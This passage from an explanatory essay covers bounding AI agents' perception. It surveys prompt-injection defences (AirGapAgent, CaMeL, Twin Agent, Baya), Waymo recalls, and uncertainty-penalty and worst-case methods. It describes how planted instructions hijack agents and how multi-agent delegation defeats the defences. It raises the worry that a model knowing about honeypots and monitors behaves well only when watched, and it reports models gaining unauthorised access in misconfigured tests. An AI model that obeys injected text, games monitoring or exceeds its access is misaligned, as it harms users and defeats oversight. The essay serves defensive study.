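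The case is stronger for filtering out descriptions of how people test and monitor AI. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives as examples honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. A model that knows how these work may behave well only when it expects someone to be watching, so withholding the information could keep an audit independent in the way Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. The paper's experiments filtered for dangerous capabilities, and it presents the extension to this use only as a hypothesis. A capable model might also recognise a test from clues in the test itself, even if it has read little about testing.

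## Language-model agents that see only what the task needs

Developers can keep a subject out of a language model by filtering its training data, but most agents run on models already trained on text about nearly every subject, and removing that knowledge is difficult. An agent's designers can control the model's *context*, the text it receives while it works, such as the user's request, stored documents, web pages and messages from other people. Limiting the context is a form of bounded perception, and designers do it mainly for security.

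A delivery robot's sensor readings only tell it about the corridor, but text that a language model reads can also act as an instruction. In an attack called *prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction in, for example, a web page, and the model may follow it as though it came from the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares language models with conventional computers, which can keep programs and data in separate areas of memory so that incoming data never runs as a program. It treats the equivalent separation for language models as an open problem that may be impossible to solve.

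A designer who cannot trust a model to ignore planted instructions can try to make those instructions harmless. The designer can withhold private data from the component that exchanges messages with outsiders, or keep outsiders' text away from the component that chooses the agent's actions.

### Selecting data before the conversation starts

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) protects private data by splitting an agent in two. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table, and the agent has a profile with the user's phone number, allergies and medications. In the usual design, one model receives the whole profile and the restaurant's questions, and decides what to reveal. A dishonest outsider can then invent a situation in which sharing medical details would be reasonable. A fixed list of secrets would not help, because details that are private at a restaurant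 may be appropriate to share with a clinic.

AirGapAgent uses two models. Let t be the task, U the user's data and q a message from the outsider.

U_min = M(t, U)

reply ~ A(q, t, U_min)

The *minimiser*, M, selects the data the task needs before the outsider sends anything. The conversational model, A, then talks to the outsider and has only the selected data. (Both models also follow a general privacy instruction from the user.)

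Since q does not appear in the first line, nothing the outsider writes can change the selection. If two users differ only in their medications and the minimiser leaves these out, A receives the same input for both, so no question can make it respond differently to them. The outsider can therefore extract at most U_min through manipulation. For the same reason, repainting a corridor does not change how the colour-blind robot behaves.

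The limit does not guarantee that U_min is small, because the minimiser is a language model and may select more data than the task needs. The selected data may also reveal some of the withheld data. For example, an email address often contains its owner's name.

### Leakage and lost information

Bagdasarian and colleagues generated 20 fictional users, each with 26 items of data, and eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a social worker's questions. This gave 4,160 combinations of user, item and task. A language model labelled each item as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each task, and the researchers checked the labels. Each test was one multiple-choice question and one answer.

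The table shows results for 2,400 of the clearer combinations. "Leaked" is the share of private items the agent revealed to a manipulative outsider, and "shared" is the share of appropriate items it gave to an honest outsider.

| Model | Leaked, full profile | Leaked, AirGapAgent | Shared, full profile | Shared, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 54.8% | 3.3% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 62.4% | 8.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
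| GPT-4 | 68.6% | 13.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2% | 9.1% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

The separation prevented at least four-fifths of the leakage in every model. For AirGapAgent, an item counts as leaked only if the minimiser selected it, so GPT-4's minimiser must have selected at least 13% of the private items by mistake. Gemini Ultra leaked 69% of private items with the full profile and 16% with the separation when the researchers used all the combinations and asked it open-ended questions.

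The drawback is that the agent sometimes lacks information it should share. The researchers did not measure how many tasks the agent completed, and the effect on completed tasks could be larger than the effect shown in the table. If a booking required five items, and Gemini Ultra's failures to share them were independent, the model would supply all five 95% of the time with the full profile but only 55% of the time with AirGapAgent. Real omissions probably occur together, because a minimiser that is wrong about a task may leave out several items at once, so fewer bookings would fail than in this example.

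These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may select data more accurately, but the limit doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

### When the request leaves something out

An honest outsider may also ask an unexpected question. In an example from Bagdasarian and colleagues, a doctor needs information about a patient's lifestyle that the user's request did not mention. If the minimiser left that information out, the conversational model cannot provide it, even if the doctor has a good reason to ask.

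Their remedy is for the agent to ask the user, who can see the doctor's question and approve the release of that one item. This restores information that the separation withholds from the minimiser, but it also lets a dishonest outsider try to mislead the user instead. The experiments did not measure how often an agent would have to ask, or how well users would judge the requests.

Frequent questions would also make an agent much less useful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that the number of interruptions depends partly on the agent's design. Agents that tracked which information came from untrusted sources completed as many tasks as a similar agent that did not, and needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals.

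*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *semantic boundary problem* for the difficulty of working out what data a plain-language request requires. A designer can decide what the delivery robot needs by listing its states and comparing their rewards, but "book me a trip" comes with no list of states to compare. In one of the paper's examples, the user's agent reads a calendar and passes the user's name and dates to a software travel agent, which passes them on to a hotel agent and a booking system. Somebody has to decide what data is necessary at each step, and the user may know only about the first step.

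Kochar and colleagues argue that agents should share as little as possible by default, and share more only with the user's informed consent. Privacy laws often allow companies to use data that is necessary for a stated purpose, and companies tend to state purposes as broad as "improving services". Allowing only the data needed for a task the user has authorised would be a narrower standard.

The wording of the task strongly affects how much private data AirGapAgent protects. When Bagdasarian and colleagues told it only the general area of a task, such as "health care", the share of private items it protected in tests with honest outsiders fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The share fell from 95.7% to 50% for film recommendations but stayed at 100% for a doctor's appointment.

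People can also disagree about what a task needs. The model that produced the labels marked holiday preferences as appropriate to share when arranging a job interview, because an employer might need them to schedule shifts. A user who found this disclosure intrusive would count it as a leak.

### Planning before reading

AirGapAgent's conversational model still reads whatever the outsider writes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

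- A *planning model* receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program to carry out the request.
- A *quarantined model* reads untrusted content and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or a summary, but cannot use any tools.
- An *interpreter* runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and can block a step that would break a security policy.

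Suppose a user asks an agent to email Maria the time of tomorrow's meeting. The planning model writes a program that finds the calendar entry, has the quarantined model extract the time, and emails the result to Maria. If someone has planted an instruction in the calendar entry, the planning model never sees it, so the instruction cannot add a step that emails anyone else.

Let u be the user's request, D the descriptions of the tools, and x₁, x₂, … the untrusted content the agent encounters. An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading everything so far:

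aₜ ~ π(· | u, D, x₁, …, xₜ)

CaMeL writes the program P first and then follows it:

P = plan(u, D)

aₜ = P(x₁, …, xₜ)

The untrusted content can supply values to the program and determine which branches the agent follows, but it cannot add branches. This guarantee is called *control-flow integrity*. The protection comes from limiting actions as well as perception, because the quarantined model reads the planted instruction but has no tools to carry it out.

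The guarantee also makes the agent's actions easier to predict, because someone can read the program before it runs. A program with four yes/no branches and no loops has between 5 and 16 possible paths, so an observer who has read it has at most four bits of uncertainty about which path the agent will take.

Outcomes are harder to predict. If someone has changed the time in the calendar entry, the agent will follow the program exactly and send Maria the wrong time. A security policy can stop the agent from sending private data to people who are not allowed to read it, but it would not detect this error, because Maria is the right recipient.

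### How many tasks a fixed plan can complete

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office software, messaging, banking and travel. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest, but later tests by other groups found a much larger one. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) comparison, CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, so the original may do better. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but that the number of completed tasks collapsed. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded.

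CaMeL seems to reduce performance less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had to add a description of the format of every tool's output to get reasonable results. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the output, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code to process the output without seeing it.

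Better planning cannot help when the untrusted text itself contains the task, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from their boss says. Long tasks that depend on feedback are also difficult. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software repair, in which an agent has to run the code, see what fails and revise its ideas about the cause.

They propose limiting how much untrusted text can influence the agent at each step, instead of excluding it. One agent reads the untrusted text but cannot carry out privileged actions. It sends short hints to a second agent, which can act but cannot read the text. The first agent knows what the second has done so far, so each hint needs to contain only the information missing for the next decision. Similarly, only information that Eysenbach and colleagues' robots could not already predict counted toward their information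 budgets.

Hu and colleagues report that their agent completes many tasks while preventing attacks. However, the protection depends on their observation that successful attacks on the newest models tend to be long. Even a 100-character hint drawn from 95 letters, digits and symbols can carry up to about 657 bits, whereas a yes/no answer carries at most one. A shorter attack that worked could get through, although the system also checks each hint with a separate detector.

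### Plans for screens and websites

Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer and the planning model cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write a program with branches for many possible situations. At each step, the program uses a quarantined model to identify what is on the screen, checks whether this matches an expected situation, and follows the corresponding branch.

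The resulting programs are long, with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. If each branch is a yes/no choice and there are no loops, a program with 40 branches can have anywhere from 41 to about a trillion paths. The guarantee still holds, but an observer who reads the program may learn much less about what the agent will do.

The protected agent retained up to 57% of the performance of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, it retained 28%. A misleading element on the screen could also cause the quarantined model to report something false, so that the program followed a legitimate branch at the wrong time. Foerster and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing several sources of information about the screen, but some attacks still worked.

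Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, had better results with websites. Their agent, Baya, writes and tests a program before it contacts the live site. If the program fails, the planning model receives only a restricted error message and can revise the program up to three times. The researchers compared Baya with *reactive* agents, which read each page before choosing their next action:

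| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced its actions | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Reactive, with browser and documented functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Reactive, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

Baya's higher success rate shows that an agent can sometimes complete more tasks when it sees less. But the researchers did much of the work beforehand, studying each website by hand and writing a documented set of functions for it, such as one that searches for products. The table does not include this preparation, and someone would have to repeat part of it whenever a site changed.

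The advantage also depended on the model and the site. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the reactive agent that had the same functions completed more tasks than Baya on both shopping sites. When both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one security test, on a discussion forum, no attack succeeded against either, but Baya completed 61% of the ordinary tasks and the reactive agent completed 92%.

Baya does not protect against sellers who misrepresent their products. If a user asks for the best-rated headphones under $200, false ratings can still determine which pair the agent buys. Chow and colleagues exclude this kind of manipulation from their security claims.

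### When the separation breaks down

An agent often passes part of its work to other agents, which can undo the separation even if CaMeL protects each one. Suppose a coordinating agent gets records from a second agent, has them summarised, and includes the summary in its instructions to a third. Although the coordinator has treated the records as untrusted throughout, the third agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model reads any order planted in the records as part of a trusted request.

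Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They assume that users can ask an agent to use any of its tools and pass the result on. Under this assumption, any group of agents that delegate work in this way lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if at least one of their tools returns untrusted content.

Their solution is to give each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate inputs. In the professional tasks, the separate inputs lowered task success by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

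GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without any of these protections. The researchers caution that this result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested in a large study.

A barrier around an agent also has to be set up correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

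### Does irrelevant context make a model less reliable?

Security aside, an agent might work better if its context contained nothing irrelevant. Imitation-trained agents sometimes did better without a misleading input, but this does not show that language models have the same problem.

The AirGapAgent experiments show little sign that irrelevant data distracts an agent from relevant data. Gemini Ultra shared 98.9% of appropriate items when it had the full profile. But that profile had only 26 items, and an agent that works for hours may accumulate far more text. The surplus data did lead Gemini Ultra to reveal more private information. In a harder set of questions, it revealed 21.5% of private items to honest outsiders when it had the full profile, compared with 7.2% with AirGapAgent.

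The experiments with Baya used newer models but changed several things at once. The reactive agent with the documented functions processed about four times as much text per task as the one with only a browser. It did better in eight of 12 combinations of model and website, and worse in two. Most of the extra text was probably useful, so the result is weak evidence about how irrelevant text affects agents.

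Chow and colleagues suggest that Baya may do well because it chooses from a focused set of functions instead of everything on a page. They did not test this explanation separately. Baya also writes and checks a whole program before acting, and it processes about twice as much text as the reactive agent with the same functions. To isolate the effect of irrelevant context, an experimenter would have to add irrelevant text to the same agent's context and change nothing else.

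Even for security, reading less text gave mixed results when the agent still chose its actions as it went. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the software site GitLab, adding the documented functions reduced the share of attacks that influenced the reactive agent from 46% to 2%. Chow and colleagues attribute such improvements to the functions returning only the requested information instead of a whole page. But with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the discussion forum, the share rose from 28% to 53%.

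## Detecting when the model no longer applies

A limit on an agent's perception or world model does little harm while the agent stays in the situations its designers had in mind. It becomes dangerous when the agent leaves those situations and keeps acting as before. Designers can guard against this by stating in advance where and when the agent may work, training it to avoid situations it knows little about, or having it choose actions that will turn out acceptably under every possibility its model leaves open.

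### Stated operating domains

An *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which a system's developers intend it to work. A robotaxi's domain may specify particular roads, speeds and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its domain in a statement and a map, and the DMV approved one version in November 2025.

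Limiting a system to a domain protects people only if the system behaves acceptably everywhere inside that domain, somebody can tell when conditions have moved outside it, and there is then something safe to do. Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 show how each of these requirements can go unmet. Most of the details come from reports Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so they are the company's own account of its mistakes.

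On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

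The car had detected the water and even classed it as possibly impassable, so the failure was in its response. Slowing down is sensible in a shallow puddle but dangerous in a deep flood, so if the car could not determine the depth, it should have treated that classification as a reason to stop.

On the same day, Waymo introduced a first remedy that narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and new maps to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This is quick, and it can use information that a car's own sensors do not provide, such as a forecast. But it did not change the driving software, so a car that meets a flood somewhere unexpected still responds as it did before. When Waymo filed its report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

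### Stopping, then driving on

Waymo's cars also had trouble with school buses, a routine part of city traffic. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. The cars stopped or began to stop, but they also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking the bus and drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and covers 3,067 vehicles.

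The older feature had caused no such trouble before the release. A change in how the cars predicted other drivers' behavior, which is one part of their world model, altered when they decided to wait for children. No description of the operating domain would have revealed this, because the roads and buses had not changed.

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the changes. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents occurred after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements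 and had received no citations since March 2026.

The count shows that cars kept passing school buses after the fix, whether from the same cause or another. The count alone does not show that the fix was ineffective, because the period after it is several times longer than the period before it, counting from the first known event of this kind in September 2025.

### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

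In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and returned to the freeways from 25 June with new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

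The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles but had no software fix ready. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

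In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, the journalist Hogan recalls meeting a rolling roadblock without knowing what it was. He slowed down and stayed behind, because police who swerve with their lights on probably don't want anyone to pass. His experience suggests that the car lacked a general concept like this, which was good enough for him without the specific concept of a rolling roadblock.

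Waymo's other recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, adds that the officer had waved the car to a stop, passing traffic blocked its view, and the car moved off because the junction looked clear. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes what may be the same collision, in Austin in May 2026, at 8 miles per hour and with no reported injuries.

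If AutoSpies is right, the car needed to remember the order to wait, which it had received a few seconds earlier. A junction with a hidden officer can look the same at one moment as a junction with no officer, but what the car observed earlier would differ.

| Recall | What the car perceived | What it did wrong | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | The bus and its signals | Stopped, then drove on | New software |
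| Floods | Water that might be impassable | Slowed but did not stop | Narrower domain |
| Construction zones | Sometimes not the zone | Entered at speed | Freeway restrictions |
| Closed lanes | Unclear | Entered and kept driving | No freeway trips |
| Hand signals | The officer, then not | Drove on when the officer was hidden | New software |

In at least three of the five cases, the cars had perceived something that should have made them wait, so better sensors alone would not have prevented these failures.

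Rivers notes that Waymo, citing its own data, says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the cars are safe around construction workers, because it averages over all trips, and few of them involve construction zones or floods. The figure does suggest that a system can do well in the conditions its developers prepared it for.

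### Penalties for uncertainty

A stated domain covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. An agent might instead estimate how well it knows each situation and stay in those it knows well.

Researchers have developed this idea mostly for *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try out actions for itself. The agent can learn a world model from the record and use it to plan, but planners tend to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Two methods from 2020 try to steer planners away from these plans.

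Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an estimate of the model's error from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the reward the model predicts, u is an estimate of how wrong the model may be about the results of action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily u is penalised. To compute u, several networks are trained to each predict a range of next states, and u is the width of the widest range. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is provably no higher than its expected return in the real world. The agent may then reject good plans, but the plans it chooses should on average do at least as well as their penalised return.

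*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) divides situations into known and unknown by comparing the predictions of several trained networks. If their predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, its results count as unknown. In the model, any such action leads to a halting state, which the agent can never leave and which carries a large penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a familiar corridor, with a predicted reward of 0.9 and an estimated error of 0.02, or a new one, with a predicted reward of 1 and an estimated error of 0.5. With λ = 1, MOPO scores the familiar corridor at 0.88 and the new one at 0.5. If MOReL's disagreement threshold is 0.1, and its networks disagree by as much as these errors, the new corridor leads to the halting state. With both methods, the robot takes the familiar corridor.

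The halting state exists only in the model. A robot trained this way learns to avoid places where it would be uncertain, but it does not stop when it becomes uncertain in a real corridor. If a porter carries it into a new corridor, its policy will still produce some action.

In one test by Yu and colleagues, the record came from a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The agent trained with the penalty achieved a return of about 2,530, slightly more than the best run in the record. The method MOPO builds on, which has no penalty, achieved about 14. The gap was much smaller in a second task, which involved jumping.

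Later methods keep the agent cautious in other ways. *COMBO* (2021) lowers the agent's estimates of value for situations that appear in the model's simulations but not in the record, without needing an error estimate. *RAMBO* (2022) trains the model to predict bad results for the agent's current policy while still fitting the record. *MOBILE* (2023) returns to comparing several networks, but measures how much they disagree about the value of what happens next, because disagreement about irrelevant details matters less to the agent. The extra network that Tian and colleagues added to their planners in 2026 has a similar purpose.

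In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on the explanation for why the penalties had worked. They replaced the learned model with the true rules of the simulated world, which removed all model error, and the existing methods failed. These methods simulate only a few steps ahead from each recorded state. The agent reaches some states only on the last of those steps, so it never learns what follows them and may greatly overrate them. With a perfect model there is no error to penalise, so nothing discourages the agent from heading for these states. The older penalties may therefore have worked partly because they happened to keep agents away from such states.

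### Choosing for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, assumes that the agent's hypotheses are incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each assigning probabilities to everything it might observe, and gives more weight to those that predict well. The usual guarantees require one of these hypotheses to be true. An agent in a hospital would need a hypothesis that correctly describes every porter, pipe and visitor.

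Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) defines an *incomplete model* as one that describes some parts of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, "the door opens on nine presses out of ten" describes only how the door responds to presses. Mathematically, an incomplete model is the convex set of all probability distributions that fit its description. Kosoy proves that a forecaster can learn from a list of such models. If the true distribution belongs to one of the sets, the forecasts eventually agree with that model's description, even if the rest of the world never becomes predictable.

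*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Alexander Appel and Kosoy introduced in 2020, extends this to decisions. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set C of distributions that its model allows:

max over π of [ min over p in C of E(total reward | π, p) ]

E is the expected value. The full theory uses more elaborate objects than sets of probabilities. These also track the reward at stake in situations that did not happen, so that learning something new does not make an agent abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

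Consider again the delivery robot without a moisture sensor, which scores 1 for driving fast on a dry floor, 0.6 for driving slowly and −50 for driving fast on a wet floor. If a share w of floors is wet, driving fast averages 1 − 51w points. The robot's choice depends on what its model claims about w:

| Claim about wet floors | Worst case, driving fast | Worst case, driving slowly | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
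| None | −50 | 0.6 | Slow |
| At most 2% | −0.02 | 0.6 | Slow |
| At most 0.5% | 0.745 | 0.6 | Fast |

In the first two rows, the robot never slips, even though it cannot detect water and may never have encountered any. If the floors are always dry, its caution loses it 0.4 points on every trip.

The third row shows that the guarantee depends on the model making no false claims. The model can leave out water, but if it states that at most 0.5% of floors are wet when the true share is 2%, the truth lies outside the set. The robot then gets −0.02 points instead of the guaranteed minimum of 0.745.

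A model can also leave too much unspecified. If it also leaves open whether driving slowly prevents slips, the worst case is −50 at either speed, and a robot that can score 0 by staying in its dock will never leave it. This method produces useful behaviour only if someone knows enough about the world to rule out most of the bad possibilities.

This kind of caution can even make actions harder to predict. Suppose cleaners close one of two corridors each night, and the robot's model does not specify which. If the robot always goes left, it is certain to fail in the worst case, when the left corridor is closed. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance of getting through whichever corridor is closed, as long as the cleaners' choice does not depend on the toss. The toss gives the robot this guarantee but leaves an observer with one bit of uncertainty about which way it will turn.

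Agents of this kind can also learn. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) bounds how far an agent's reward falls short of the best worst-case reward while it learns which incomplete model holds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the analysis to a much wider range of problems but does not address how to compute the decisions efficiently. The support for this approach therefore consists of theorems, whereas the other two approaches have been used in robotaxis and simulated robots.

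### Differences that never reach the detector

A detector can respond only to its inputs. If they follow the same distribution inside and outside the intended conditions, it will raise the alarm equally often in both. More generally,

P(alarm | outside) ≤ P(alarm | inside) + D

where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs. Suppose that the readings from a robot's wheels differ between wet and dry floors by D = 0.3, and that the hospital tolerates false alarms on 1% of dry floors. No detector that uses only these readings can then catch more than 31% of wet floors, however much computing power it has. Learned maps of blind spots have the same limit.

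This objection applies fully to uncertainty penalties, because the networks all learn from the same record and receive the same inputs. If the record contains no wet floors and the robot has no moisture sensor, the penalty will be low everywhere. If 2% of the recorded floors were wet, the networks may learn that the robot can slip on any floor, and the penalty will be about the same in every corridor. Either way, the penalty does not rise when the floor ahead is wet.

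A stated domain works better when the people who enforce it have information that the agent lacks. Weather controls can take a robotaxi off a road before it rains, and a hospital can give its robot the cleaners' timetable. After the construction incidents, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. But maps and timetables don't show unplanned events, such as a burst pipe or a rolling roadblock that police set up a minute ago.

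The main advantage of worst-case choice here is that it needs no alarm. The slow robot in the table is safe on wet floors because it treats every floor as possibly wet. But this works only if the designer has allowed for the relevant possibility. A designer who has never thought about water may write a model with the implicit assumption that a robot's stopping distance is always the same.

### When stopping is dangerous

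Even a perfect detector helps only if the agent can then do something safe. Developers often make it stop. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the replies came late.

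The cars had recognised that something was unusual, and asking for help was reasonable for any one of them. It failed because they all asked at once. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If an outage raises the number of requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. A test with one car and one dark signal would not reveal this delay.

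As a remedy, Waymo said it would send its cars information about local power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

A single stopped car can also block traffic. The Autopian describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance until a police officer moved the car, apparently without seriously delaying the ambulance. On a freeway, a stopped car is itself a hazard, which is a good reason to keep a system off the road in conditions it cannot handle instead of relying on it to stop when it meets them.

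The value of an alarm depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm a stop does. Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever a detector reports water, and the detector catches 90% of wet floors but also reports water on 5% of dry ones. If 2% of floors are wet and a slip loses 50 points, the detector saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 50 = 0.9 points per trip. It also stops the robot on 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of trips, and nearly three-quarters of these stops are on dry floors. The detector is worth having only if each stop loses less than 0.9/0.067, or about 13 points. A stop may do less harm than this in a quiet corridor but more in front of an operating theatre.

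None of the three approaches settles this by itself. A domain specifies where a system may drive, but not how it should leave a place outside the domain. In MOReL's model, the penalty for halting is the same in a corridor as in a lift doorway. Choosing the action with the best worst case can weigh stopping against driving on, but only if the model includes some information about what happens to an agent that stops. If the model leaves this open too, stopping may look as bad as any other action.

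The school-bus recall shows how hard it is to set a default. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, because a stationary car can do harm, and this feature led them to pass school buses with flashing lights. The new software prioritizes waiting at a stopped school bus. But a car should get out of the way of an ambulance, so it needs to perceive which of the two it is facing, and its world model must represent why the difference matters.
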